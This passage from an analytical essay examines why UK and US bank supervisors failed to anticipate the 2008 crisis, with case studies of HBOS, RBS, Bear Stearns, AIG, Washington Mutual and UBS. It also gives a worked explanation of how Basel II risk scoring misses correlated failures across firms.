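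To supervise HBOS's overseas business, the FSA relied on local regulators and on HBOS's central risk department. The Australian regulator was APRA, whose scoring system was deliberately severe. But the FSA team seems to have been unclear about how much of HBOS's Australian corporate lending APRA was overseeing, so FSA officials could easily have assumed that APRA was examining the loans.

James Crosby, HBOS's chief executive until July 2006, also sat on the FSA's Board. The inquiry found no evidence that he had used the position to influence HBOS's supervision. Members of the FSA's executive committee had little contact with retail banks or their supervisors unless something had gone wrong, and left a fairly junior team to challenge the leaders of a very large bank.

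After Northern Rock's failure, the FSA's leaders became closely involved and the supervision team made HBOS's funding its top priority. By then it was too late to change the bank's balance sheet much. The FCA and PRA concluded that more sceptical supervision before the crisis could have led to a different outcome, but only with a larger and more experienced team and the support of the FSA's leaders. That seems right. In 2005 supervisors needed to keep asking about the problems they had already found at HBOS, and to check the answers, rather than discover anything new.

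### RBS: risks outside the framework

RBS failed on 7 October 2008, when it first received emergency lending from the Bank of England. The government put £45.5 billion of capital into the bank, and three years later its stake was worth about £20 billion. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) attributed most of the supervisory shortcomings to the way the FSA had chosen to supervise large banks. Unlike at Northern Rock, staff had mostly carried out that approach as intended. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, had taken a similar view of HBOS. According to the Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009), he told MPs that its supervision was "competent execution" of a mistaken philosophy.

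The FSA supervised its largest banks with small teams, which its leaders regarded as an achievement. In June 2005 McCarthy wrote to assure Tony Blair, the Prime Minister, that the FSA used only a fraction of the resources that American regulators applied to banks of similar size and importance. RBS's fastest-growing business was its investment bank, but its supervisors worked in the FSA's retail division, as a minister later confirmed in Hansard's *Royal Bank of Scotland (FSA Report) Debate* (2011).

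For most of the period from 2005, supervisors did little fundamental analysis of what RBS owned or how likely its borrowers were to repay. RBS wrote off £32.5 billion on loans between 2007 and 2010, with losses concentrated in commercial property. It lost £17.7 billion on credit trading, which involved the complicated securities that received most of the publicity. To find the larger loss, an examiner needed to look at the loans but did not need to understand the most obscure products on the trading floor.

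As far as the FSA's inquiry could tell, RBS never broke the minimum capital rules. The inquiry later recalculated RBS's position using stricter definitions that regulators agreed in 2010, and found that its best-quality capital at the end of 2007 was about 2% of risk-weighted assets. The new minimum was 4.5%, and the largest banks would need 9.5% in normal times to pay dividends freely. Supervisors could not have made this calculation in 2007 because the definitions did not exist, and the official standard they were using was far too low.

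The gap in liquidity was worse. ARROW included a score for a bank's liquidity, but the FSA gave supervisors little to base it on. Its existing rules, the Sterling Stock Regime, were not adequate to identify or limit RBS's large short-term borrowing in other currencies. The FSA had recognised weaknesses in these rules in a 2003 discussion paper. In April 2004 it decided not to consult on replacing them, partly because it was prioritising capital reform, and left further progress to slow international negotiations.

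A later international standard requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover the cash it would lose in a month of severe stress. The inquiry estimated that at the end of August 2008 RBS had between 18% and 32% of the required amount, a shortfall of at least £125 billion. This gives an idea of how much risk a bank could take without breaking the rules then in force. It does not show what RBS's position would have been under the later standard, because RBS would presumably have behaved differently had that standard applied.

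RBS told the FSA in April 2007 that it intended to lead a group of banks in a takeover of ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank. Because ABN AMRO was resisting, it supplied only "two lever arch folders and a CD" of private information that April. RBS's board went ahead anyway. The group bought ABN AMRO that autumn, and RBS paid its share mainly with borrowed money, most of it short-term. The purchase weakened RBS's capital position, made it more dependent on wholesale funding and gave it more of the credit securities that were losing value.

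RBS did not need the FSA's approval for the takeover, and the FSA had no defined procedure for assessing a takeover by a bank it supervised. Between April and the autumn, the FSA did not test in detail the likely effect on RBS's capital and liquidity, or challenge RBS enough on how little it knew about what it was buying. In the autumn, with wholesale markets already in trouble, the FSA concluded that RBS could manage the purchase and would run short of liquidity only in an extreme scenario, which it considered "very unlikely".

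The FSA later accepted that it could arguably have blocked the deal by less direct means, such as demanding more capital, if it had been really determined. But in April 2007 supervisors had no form that would have led them to consider such a step, and they generally accepted a board's assurances about its major decisions. A score based on RBS as it stood then would also have been out of date on the day the purchase was completed, because the purchase made RBS a much larger and weaker bank.

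From late 2007 the FSA became stricter. It pushed RBS to raise £12 billion from shareholders, which the bank announced in April 2008. The amount seemed large at the time but proved too small after Lehman Brothers collapsed and lenders lost confidence in banks generally. Supervisors had no score for the risk of such a general loss of confidence. John Varley, the chief executive of Barclays, told the Treasury Committee that the FSA's supervision of Barclays had not shown the failings seen at Northern Rock. He thought "the big miss" was the risk to the system as a whole.

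### Basel II, fair treatment and the supervisors' time

The FSA was responsible for both prudential supervision, which concerns the basic soundness of banks, and conduct supervision, which concerns how firms treat their customers, and the two competed for attention. Conduct work seemed more urgent when no bank had failed recently and customers were complaining about bad products. The FSA team supervising HBOS gave priority to a conduct initiative called Treating Customers Fairly and to the introduction of Basel II, both large projects set by the FSA's leaders.

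Supervisors and bank staff spent a great deal of time on Basel II's new capital calculations. These did not cover liquidity, and the work left fewer hours for examining loans and funding. The loss of attention was harder to notice because Basel II was itself prudential work, and the head of the FSA could have cited it as evidence that the regulator took bank failure seriously. The Treasury Committee thought the Basel rules had arguably made matters worse by distracting leading experts. The FSA also found that people had believed Basel II would keep the banking system sound by itself, which encouraged them to treat prudential risks as less pressing than fair treatment of customers.

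The department that supervised large banks lost 20 people in four years while its workload grew, according to Pollock. Managers believed they could make do with fewer, better supervisors. The internal auditors worried that this had "squeezed out" some fundamentals, including work on liquidity. Senior managers also spent time on takeovers and other large transactions, including the competing bids for ABN AMRO by RBS's group and Barclays.

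The FSA's Board was unlikely to correct the balance, because it heard so little about the prudential risks of banks. These risks were the subject of one of the 61 major topics on its agenda before the crisis, one of 110 items from the chief executive and five of 229 items on retail business. The Board did not make decisions about individual firms, but it received briefings on them and could ask questions. According to the FCA and PRA, no report to the Board before the crisis raised a prudential issue about HBOS.

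Politicians wanted light supervision too. Turner told the Treasury Committee that if the FSA had tried to restrain mortgage lending in 2004, many people, perhaps including MPs, would have accused it of keeping ordinary families from owning homes. Mervyn King, the Governor of the Bank of England, thought that a profitable bank warned about its risks would have asked the FSA to prove that the risks would end badly, which the FSA could not have done, and would then have lobbied the government. The FCA and PRA thought it "inherently unlikely" that the FSA's leaders would have proposed higher capital requirements or limits on banks' growth before the summer of 2007.

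The Treasury Committee found Turner's account plausible but did not accept it as an excuse. Parliament had made the FSA independent, so it did not need politicians' permission to supervise banks properly. The Committee is right about much of what went wrong, because no minister had told the FSA to give Northern Rock to an insurance team or to stop checking whether HBOS had fixed its controls. Other measures would have been harder to take. A cap on mortgage lending would have caused a political row in 2004, and it would have been difficult for one country alone to make every large bank hold far more capital.

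## 2004 to 2008: American firms that fell between supervisors

The FSA supervised every bank in Britain, so it could at least compare them and move staff from one to another. In the United States, a firm's legal form determined who supervised it. The Federal Reserve supervised companies that owned commercial banks. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised thrifts (savings banks that mostly make home loans) and their parent companies. State officials supervised insurers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated firms that traded securities for customers.

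Each agency looked for the biggest risks among the firms it supervised. No agency was responsible for comparing the risks of investment banks with those of insurers, so a firm could endanger the whole financial system while its legal category received very little supervision.

### How American examiners rated banks

Federal examiners rated a bank's condition on six components, known as CAMELS: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They scored each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), then used judgement rather than an average to give the bank a composite score on the same scale. According to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), a bank rated 2 was fundamentally sound, with moderate weaknesses that its managers were able and willing to correct, while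 a bank rated 4 generally had unsafe practices. A main purpose of the ratings was to identify banks that might fail and needed extra attention.

Like the Canadian rating, CAMELS had no score for impact, and agencies allowed for size separately. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) assigned a full-time examiner to each of the eight largest institutions it insured. It also used the composite score to set insurance premiums. Until 2007, a bank with plenty of capital and a rating of 1 or 2 paid nothing, while one with the same capital and a rating of 4 or 5 paid 17 cents a year per $100 of deposits.

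### The SEC's voluntary programme

Investment banks had no CAMELS rating because they were not legally banks. The SEC regulated their brokerage subsidiaries, but no agency had clear legal authority over any of the five largest groups as a whole: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. This became a problem for them when the European Union decided to restrict foreign financial groups that had no group-wide supervisor at home.

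In 2004 the SEC offered to fill the gap with its Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. A firm that joined let the SEC examine the whole group. In return, its brokerage could use mathematical models to calculate its required capital, on better terms than under the standard rule. All five joined. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), the SEC had about 13 people to monitor them and seven to inspect them.

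The firms had to keep their capital above 10% of risk-weighted assets and be able to last a year without unsecured loans (loans without collateral). The second requirement assumed that lenders would still lend against good collateral. Bear Stearns met both requirements to the end. In early March 2008 it had $21 billion of liquid assets, more than four times the $5 billion the SEC required. Within days lenders were refusing to lend to it even against high-quality securities, and on 14 March it took emergency funding from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed).

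Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, described Bear Stearns as a well-capitalised firm that had suffered a crisis of confidence. The SEC Office of Inspector General thought lenders might have lost confidence because the firm had too little capital. Bear Stearns's assets were about 33 times its capital, and the programme set no limit on that ratio. Some critics blamed the SEC for giving up an older limit that kept debt below 15 times net capital. That limit may have done little to restrain the groups' borrowing, though, because it covered only their brokerage subsidiaries, which could choose a different test instead.

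SEC staff knew about many of Bear Stearns's weaknesses but did not make the firm reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. Before it joined the programme, they already knew that its holdings of mortgage securities were growing and had exceeded its internal limits. They also learned that its risk managers were short of staff and sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages. An economist who assisted the audit found no sign that SEC staff had pressed the firm to raise capital before March 2008, and the Inspector General concluded that they had acted as if they had no mandate to do so while its capital ratio stayed above 10%. The Basel II rules called for supervisors to step in well before a firm reached the minimum.

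The audit found that the SEC had admitted four of the five firms before finishing its inspections of them, though it did not try to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed. In a separate programme covering 146 brokers, the SEC studied the filings of only six in depth, which it chose by their customers' accounts and cash balances. That is a reasonable way to protect customers, but it would not identify a firm whose failure would frighten other lenders.

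By 21 September 2008, Lehman was bankrupt, Bank of America had agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had approval to come under Federal Reserve supervision. The SEC closed the programme five days later. Cox said the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work", according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*. But SEC staff had made little attempt to pressure Bear Stearns, so a compulsory programme with the same staff and tests might well have failed too, even though a firm is harder to pressure when it can leave.

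### AIG and its savings bank

The insurer AIG had about $1 trillion in assets at the end of 2007. It also owned a savings bank with $1.1 billion in assets in 2010, about 0.1 per cent of that amount. Owning the bank, which the OTS had chartered in 1999, made AIG a thrift holding company, so the OTS supervised the whole group. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that AIG's success in selecting a weak American regulator had contributed to its failure, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

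Much of the danger was in a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, that sold credit default swaps. In these contracts, the seller collects a regular fee and promises to cover the loss if a loan or bond goes bad. The swaps resemble insurance, but the law barred state insurance regulators from regulating them. AIG guaranteed the subsidiary's promises, so customers relied on AIG's excellent credit rating and often did not ask for collateral at the start. When mortgage securities fell in value, customers demanded large amounts of collateral.

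Finn (2010), an OTS regional director, defended the agency before Congress's oversight panel in *Statement of Michael E. Finn*. He said the law on thrift holding companies existed to protect the thrift. The OTS examined the rest of the group mainly to see whether it might harm AIG's thrift, with which AIG Financial Products had never done business. For most of the group, the OTS relied on other regulators, which supervised entities holding about 85% of AIG's capital.

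The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which monitored the government's rescue spending, accepted that the swaps themselves were outside the OTS's authority. But it said that, as supervisor of the parent company, the OTS had "the power and the duty" to make AIG reduce its risks. The panel also doubted that the OTS, or even a more coherent set of regulators, could have stopped a build-up of risk that AIG's own managers did not understand.

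The OTS became more critical of AIG over time. In a letter of 10 March 2008, it complained that AIG's oversight of the swaps business lacked independence and transparency, according to Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008). A year later, the acting head of the OTS, Scott Polakoff, told lawmakers that the agency should have made AIG stop creating swaps and sell some of those it had, according to Wutkowski's *AIG's regulator says should have stepped in sooner*.

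The first of those orders would have helped only if it had come early. AIG Financial Products chose to stop writing the riskiest swaps in December 2005 because it saw that mortgage lenders were lowering their standards. By then it had taken on about $80 billion of these swaps, part of a much larger swaps business. From 2006 on, the OTS could have reduced the danger only by making AIG sell or offset contracts that still looked safe, and AIG would surely have objected.

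AIG had another large problem in its insurance companies, which did have close supervision. They lent out securities they owned and took cash as collateral. They had to return or renew most of this cash about every two weeks, yet they invested much of it in mortgage securities that would not repay for years. At its peak this portfolio was worth $90 billion, nearly as much as the $100 billion in assets at AIG Financial Products. According to Finn, the insurers' own regulators had approved the investment agreements. A state insurance regulator could see one company's share of the lending, but was poorly placed to judge what would happen if every borrower wanted its cash back while the swaps customers were demanding collateral.

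### Washington Mutual: 545 findings

The OTS spent a lot of examiner time on Washington Mutual, a Seattle thrift with over $300 billion in assets and the largest firm it supervised. The examination that began in January 2007 took 31,521 hours, up from 17,825 in 2003. If an examiner works 1,800 hours a year, that is more than 17 people working full time for a year. By comparison, the SEC had about 20 monitors and inspectors for all five investment banks.

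In 2005 Washington Mutual's managers moved from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages towards riskier loans. They expected subprime loans to be over seven times as profitable to sell. By the end of 2007, 47% of the home loans on its balance sheet were "option" mortgages, which allowed borrowers to pay less than the interest they owed and add the rest to their debt. On 73% of its option mortgages, borrowers could state their income without supporting documents. Fourteen employees oversaw more than 34,000 outside brokers.

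OTS examiners spotted most of this. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General counted 545 findings in the memoranda that examiners sent the bank between 2003 and 2008, many of them about careless lending. The OTS still gave the bank a composite rating of 2 every year from 2001 to 2007. Examiners later explained that it was hard to justify a lower score for the bank's loans while it was making money and borrowers were repaying. The OTS's own guidance warned that recent profits did not prove that risky loans were sound. While house prices were rising, borrowers who could not afford their loans could often refinance, so even bad lending produced few defaults.

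The OTS relied largely on Washington Mutual's own database to track whether the bank had fixed its problems. It took no formal enforcement action over the bank's soundness. In March 2008 it asked the board for a resolution promising improvements. The bank's regulatory relations officer drafted the resolution. Two OTS managers objected that it required no specific corrections, but their regional director approved it. A tougher agreement followed on 7 September, after the OTS had granted the bank's request to drop an outside review of its board. Depositors withdrew a net $16.7 billion in the eight days after Lehman's bankruptcy, and on 25 September the OTS closed the bank.

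The FDIC had been scoring the bank separately, from A (low risk to the insurance fund) to E (serious concern). Its scores got worse well before the official rating did:

| Insurance period | FDIC's own score | CAMELS composite | Capital category | Insurance price category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | B | 2 | Well capitalised | Safest of nine |
| July 2004 | B/C | 2 | Well capitalised | Safest of nine |
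| June 2007 | C | 2 | Well capitalised | Safest of four |
| March 2008 | D | 3 | Well capitalised | Second safest of four |
| June 2008 | E | 3 | Well capitalised | Second safest of four |

The FDIC's rules tied its insurance premiums to the CAMELS rating and the capital category, so its own doubts about Washington Mutual had no effect on what the bank paid. The FDIC also couldn't easily investigate those doubts. An agreement between the agencies required it to show that a bank was very risky before its examiners could get full access, but it needed access to show this. When the FDIC argued for a lower rating in 2008, the OTS resisted until a week before the bank failed. JPMorgan Chase bought the bank without any loss to the insurance fund, but the FDIC had estimated the likely cost of liquidation at $41.5 billion, enough to empty the fund.

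The second opinion before 2007 was a B/C, which meant only slightly more than ordinary concern, and the FDIC passed up a small increase in the bank's premium in 2007. The inspectors general admitted that nobody could be sure tougher action would have saved the bank, but they thought it might have reduced the losses if it had come in 2006 or 2007.

Senate investigators concluded that the OTS was patient with Washington Mutual because it saw the bank as a "constituent", and that it put more effort into keeping the FDIC out than into supervising the bank, according to American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs*. Washington Mutual provided 12% to 15% of the OTS's fee income, and a thrift could switch charters and pay a different agency instead. The OTS therefore had a good reason to avoid upsetting its largest firm, though this does not prove that money influenced the rating.

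Supervisors who could not easily lose their banks were deferential too. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had missed the crisis, and gave him unlimited access (PropertyCasualty360, *Inside the New York Fed*, 2014). Beim found that examiners deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors. Managers wanted everyone to agree before the New York Fed took a position, which tended to weaken the examiners' findings.

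### Vehicles and money market funds

Some of the riskiest activity had no bank supervisor. A bank could use an off-balance-sheet vehicle, for example, to reduce its measured risk while keeping most of the actual risk. The small bank described earlier has £100 of assets and £4 of capital. If it sells £30 of its loans to a vehicle, which pays for them by issuing short-term notes, and uses the money to repay wholesale lenders, its capital rises from 4% to 5.7% of its assets. But if it has promised to support the vehicle and investors decline to renew the notes, it has to find £30 when it has only £10 in cash and bonds.

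Money market funds were often on the other side of such deals. They took cash from households and companies, lent it for short periods to banks and other borrowers, and let investors withdraw at a fixed price of $1 a share. This is close to what a bank does, but the funds had no deposit insurance and almost no capital. The SEC regulated them as investment products, so they had no CAMELS rating or bank examiners. The run on them in September 2008 began when the Reserve Primary Fund, which had lent to Lehman, could no longer pay a full dollar a share.

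The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that this "shadow banking system" rivaled the traditional one in size but lacked the protections Congress had built for banks after earlier panics. An agency could have scored every bank's balance sheet correctly and still known little about these vehicles and funds.

### The Commission and its dissenters

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission thought that letting firms choose their regulators had led to "a race to the weakest supervisor". It also said that regulators had left powers unused, such as the SEC's power to make the investment banks hold more capital and the New York Fed's power to restrain Citigroup, one of the largest commercial banks. The Commission argued that agencies could have asked for any authority they lacked.

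Six of the ten commissioners endorsed these conclusions. The four Republicans dissented, complaining among other things that the majority's explanation was "too broad" (KUNC, *Human Action and Inaction Caused 2008 Financial Crisis, Report Concludes*, 2011). Three of them, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, wrote a joint dissent that offered ten essential causes instead.

The fourth, Peter Wallison, thought the Commission had never properly asked why lenders made so many weak mortgages, and he repeated this argument in RealClearMarkets' *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (2011). According to the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2011), he wanted the government to reduce or end its involvement in the mortgage market and considered heavy new financial regulation unnecessary.

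Wallison's question is fair, but the answer would not excuse the supervisors. Whoever was to blame for the mortgages, Bear Stearns did not have to own so many of them with assets 33 times its capital, and the SEC could have objected. The dissenters have a stronger case when they doubt that one explanation covers everything. A race to the weakest supervisor explains AIG well and Washington Mutual fairly well, but not Northern Rock, HBOS or RBS, which had no rival British agency to choose.

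## 2008 to 2012: why firm-by-firm scores could not see correlated failure

British and American supervisors worked under different laws and made different mistakes, yet some of the largest banks in both countries needed rescue within the same few weeks of 2008. Better judgements about each firm would have made some of them safer, but supervisors still would not have known from those judgements how likely the firms were to fail at the same time, because that depends on what the firms have in common.

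### Ten banks with the same score

Suppose a supervisor oversees ten banks of equal size and correctly estimates that each has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If the banks fail for unrelated reasons, such as a fraud at one and a bad takeover at another, five or more will fail in the same year about seven times in ten million years.

In a second country, all ten banks hold the same kind of mortgage. Each year there is a 2% chance of a housing crash, and in a crash each bank has a 90% chance of failing. In other years each bank has about a 0.2% chance of failing. A bank's overall chance of failing in a given year is still about 2% (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.002 = 0.01996). But five or more banks fail together about once every 50 years, because at least five fail in nearly every crash.

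| | Unrelated failures | Shared mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank's chance of failing in a year | 2% | 2% |
| Average number of failures per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of years with no failures | 82% | 96% |
| Share of years with five or more failures | 0.00007% | 2% |

As in the earlier, simpler example of ten banks, correct scores are the same in both cases, so a supervisor would send staff to the same places. The same arithmetic would apply to ten products that all ran on one AI model.

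Multiplying each bank's impact by its probability of failure also gives the same total in both countries. Over 50 years, each country can expect about ten failures. Healthy banks can take over the failed ones if the failures come one at a time, as JPMorgan Chase did with Washington Mutual, but there may be no healthy bank left to do this if they all come in the same week.

The second country also looks safer most of the time. It has about a two-in-three chance of going 20 years without a crash, and during those years its banks fail at only a tenth of the rate the supervisor expected. A supervisor who learned from this experience would conclude that the 2% scores were too pessimistic and lower them.

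Something like this seems to have happened before the crisis. Adair Turner's 2009 review for the FSA quoted an April 2006 report in which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) argued that banks had made the financial system more resilient by spreading their credit risk among other investors. The report cited "fewer bank failures" as a sign of this. Other IMF documents warned that credit was growing too fast in several countries, but according to Turner, rich countries often ignored these warnings.

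### How Basel II set the capital for a loan

The Basel II rules also dealt with risk one item at a time, and their designers did this deliberately. A bank with its supervisor's permission could use the "internal ratings-based" approach, in which it put its own estimates of risk into an official formula. The formula gave the capital the bank needed for each loan. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors from major economies, sets it out term by term. Written slightly more compactly, it is:

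K = (LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)] − PD × LGD) × maturity adjustment

K is the required capital as a share of the loan. The last column below gives values for an invented mortgage.

| Term | Meaning | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | Chance that the borrower defaults within a year, in normal conditions | The bank | 1% |
| LGD | Share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults during a downturn | The bank | 20% |
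| R | How closely borrowers' fortunes follow the general economy, from 0 to 1 | The Committee | 0.15 |
| 0.999 | How bad a year the capital should cover (only one year in 1,000 is worse) | The Committee | 0.999 |
| N and G | The bell curve and its inverse, which convert between probabilities and distances from the average | Standard mathematics | |
| Maturity adjustment | Extra capital for longer loans | The Committee | None for mortgages |

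The formula comes from a simple model of default. Each borrower's assets rise and fall in value, partly with the economy and partly for reasons specific to the borrower, and the borrower defaults if the assets fall too far. G(PD) converts the 1% chance of default into how far they must fall, which is 2.33 standard deviations below their average. The rest of the expression in square brackets adjusts that distance for a terrible year in the economy, which brings every borrower closer to default. N then converts the new distance back into a probability, which is 11% for this mortgage.

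So in a one-in-a-thousand year, about 11 of every 100 such borrowers would default instead of one. The bank would lose 20% of each of those loans, or 2.2% of the total. It should already have covered the expected loss of 0.2% out of interest and provisions (money set aside for bad loans), so it needs capital for the other 2%, which is £2 on a £100 mortgage. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, £2 of capital supports £25 of risk-weighted assets, so the mortgage has a risk weight of 25%.

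Banks must hold more capital against longer loans to companies. With the same 1% chance of default, a five-year loan requires about 70% more capital than a one-year loan.

The result depends heavily on R, which the Basel Committee called the asset correlation. If R were 0.30 instead of 0.15, the example mortgage would need £4.29 of capital. The Committee derived R for mortgages partly from records of past losses and partly by working backwards from the capital that large banks thought they needed. If those banks had underestimated how many mortgages could default at the same time, the Committee's value for R was probably too low as well.

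Banks could also get PD wrong together. A bank whose records covered only years of rising house prices might estimate a 0.5% chance of default instead of 1%, which would cut the capital for the mortgage to £1.25. Other banks in the same country would have lent through the same boom, so they would probably make the same mistake.

The example mortgage needs £2 of capital whether the bank already has thousands of mortgages in the same town or none. The Committee called this "portfolio invariance" and considered it vital. It wanted rules that many countries could use, and thought working out how each new loan fitted with a bank's existing loans would be too complex for most banks and supervisors.

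To get this simplicity, the Committee had to assume that a bank has very many small loans, so that borrowers' individual misfortunes cancel out. The model then uses a single factor, roughly the state of the global economy, to represent everything that hurts many borrowers at once. The Committee set the requirements for well-diversified banks and expected supervisors to deal separately with the others.

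The calculation does not depend on what other banks hold either. The Committee chose the 99.9% standard because it judged that supervisors would accept a bank's losses exceeding its capital once in a thousand years on average. If every bank holds the minimum capital, is as diversified as the model assumes and depends on the same economy, the model implies that they all run out of capital in the same year. Yet the capital requirement would have been the same if their bad years had been unrelated.

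Basel II probably came too late to cause much of the crisis. Northern Rock, for example, got permission to use its own models only in mid-2007. Many of the worst losses at the big international banks were also on securities held for trading, which came under different rules. Turner thought supervisors had paid too little attention to those securities because Basel II hardly changed the rules for them.

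### UBS and the safest slices

UBS, a Swiss bank, wrote down its assets by about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. Its lawyers and internal auditors prepared an account of what had gone wrong, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, and the bank published a summary in April 2008. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, which supervised UBS, then made its own inquiries, and its report *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the bank's conclusions on every important point.

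Before the crisis, people generally considered UBS's balance sheet one of the best among its peers. After losing heavily on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, the bank had preferred securities it could sell easily to loans it could not. Its leaders repeatedly refused its investment bank's requests for higher risk limits. A supervisor who scored UBS on its management and controls would have had some reason to give it good marks.

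UBS's largest source of losses was collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make a CDO, a bank pools slices of many mortgage securities and cuts the pool into new slices. The top slice, called super senior, loses money only after losses have wiped out all the slices below it. It was rated AAA, the highest rating available, and paid very little interest because investors thought it almost free of risk. The low interest made it hard to sell, so UBS kept the super senior slices of the CDOs it made. UBS held about $50 billion of them just before the crisis and wrote them down by about $21.7 billion.

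The top slice is safe only if the securities in the pool do not all go bad together. A CDO might be made from 100 mortgage securities, each with a 5% chance of becoming worthless, and have a top slice that loses money only if more than 40 of them become worthless. That slice would almost never lose money if the securities failed independently, but it would lose money 5% of the time if they all failed together whenever they failed, because of a national fall in house prices. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission criticised UBS for treating a AAA rating on a CDO as equivalent to one on a government or company bond, when the lower slices of a CDO can disappear quite suddenly in a falling market.

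UBS held the CDOs for trading, so it calculated the capital they required from value at risk, an estimate of the largest loss a portfolio is likely to suffer over a short period. Because of the rating, UBS's model showed almost no risk. The CDOs therefore needed little capital, and managers did not see them in key internal reports.

UBS's reports to senior managers also left out positions it considered hedged, although some of the hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. Such a hedge on a $1 billion position would pay at most $40 million, but the entire position would be left out of the totals. UBS later acknowledged that its investment bank's reliance on value at risk had been "inappropriate", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

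Even UBS's emergency reserve contained similar securities. The bank had used Japanese government bonds as part of this reserve until its credit officers downgraded Japan in late 2002 or early 2003. It then started buying securities backed by American loans, according to *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*. By June 2007 the desk managing the reserve had $30 billion of these and assumed it could sell them within a month at an acceptable price. It could not do so when the crisis came, and UBS wrote down its liquidity reserves by $1.99 billion.

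The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that virtually every other firm in the market had made the same mistakes as UBS. This made the mistakes more dangerous. Towards the end of the boom, the CDO business could continue only because UBS, Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and others were willing to keep the super senior slices that few investors wanted. On 1 April 2008, UBS announced about $19 billion of new write-downs and Deutsche Bank announced about $4 billion, according to the Associated Press' *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008).

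An examiner at any one of these banks would have found many top-rated securities, which by themselves were no cause for alarm. Someone would have had to add up the holdings of many banks in several countries to discover that banks had kept much of the risk they were supposed to be passing on.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, one of the supervisors that missed the subprime crisis, was somewhat generous in saying that nobody could have foreseen how the crisis would unfold or how quickly. Some of UBS's competitors had started reducing their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006, and UBS's own researchers gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" But those researchers did not expect AAA securities to suffer, so a manager who had read everything they published might still have kept the super senior slices.

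### Shared exposure, contagion and procyclical behaviour

UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup owned similar securities, so a fall in American house prices hurt all of them, whether or not they dealt with one another. A supervisor can look for such shared exposures by comparing what banks own.

Contagion occurs when one firm's losses spread to others through the contracts between them, as Lehman's did to the Reserve Primary Fund. UBS was exposed to contagion from monolines, the specialist insurers it paid to cover losses on some of its CDOs. An insurer with many such contracts becomes more likely to default as the CDOs lose value, and UBS did not allow for this, so the protection was least reliable when UBS needed it most. To anticipate contagion, a supervisor has to know what firms owe each other.

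Firms behave procyclically when they respond to a boom or a slump in ways that make it bigger, like the banks in Borio's warning that all prudently sell assets at once. Suppose the small bank described earlier, with £100 of assets and £4 of capital, wants to keep its capital at 4% of assets. If it loses £1, it has £3 of capital and must shrink to £75 of assets, so it sells £24. If sales by many banks then push prices down by 1%, it loses another £0.75 on its remaining assets and has to sell £18 more, bringing its total sales to £42 after an initial loss of £1. A supervisor cannot find this in the banks' accounts, and has to work out how the banks will all react and how that will affect prices.

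All of these happened within days of one another in September 2008, and it is hard to say how much damage each did.

### Who was responsible for the whole

In Britain, nobody clearly had the job of connecting the risks at individual banks with the stability of the system. The FCA and PRA quoted the Treasury's 2011 assessment that the issue had "fallen between the institutional cracks". The Bank of England was responsible for financial stability but had few tools to protect it. The FSA had the tools, but it had so many other objectives that it did not concentrate enough on stability.

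The FSA would have had data to help it identify risks to the system. It also had specialist teams for each part of the financial industry, including banking, and part of their job was to spot trends that might not be visible at a single firm. But these teams and the supervisors of individual firms did not share information effectively, and the FSA did too little to compare similar firms or study emerging risks.

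These teams make the method harder to judge, because the FSA knew that it could miss things by looking at one firm at a time and had set them up to compensate. One could blame the failure on staff who did not make the arrangement work, or on a framework that did not separately score a risk common to many banks.

### Bad method or bad execution?

The FCA and PRA concluded in 2015 that the FSA's high-level approach to supervising important firms had been "sound" but "poorly executed". The supervision of HBOS was good evidence of poor execution. But they also said the FSA's approach to prudential supervision had not been appropriate for maintaining confidence in the markets. It is hard to see how both can be true unless the sound part was little more than the principle of putting most effort into the biggest risks. The reforms they credited with addressing the failings included a new Bank of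 England committee to look for systemic risks, which is a change in the design of supervision.

Turner had put more weight on the design in 2009. The first fault he listed was the focus on individual institutions instead of the whole system, which he called a common failing of supervisors around the world. He thought the FSA's approach reflected a belief that markets mostly correct themselves and that a bank's board can judge its risks better than a regulator can.

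He also criticised how the FSA handled particular firms. He thought that even where its staff had worked to a high standard, the FSA had not pushed hard enough against business models that were too risky for the bank using them. When several banks adopted the same models, the danger to the whole system grew.

Black and Baldwin (2010) identified limits that better staff would not remove. A regulator focused on each firm's own risks may pay too little attention to the cumulative effect of the same failing at many firms. They also warned of "model myopia", in which officials become committed to an old list of risks because following the official framework is safest for them. Hampton's random inspections would help with model myopia only if the inspectors put the usual framework aside.

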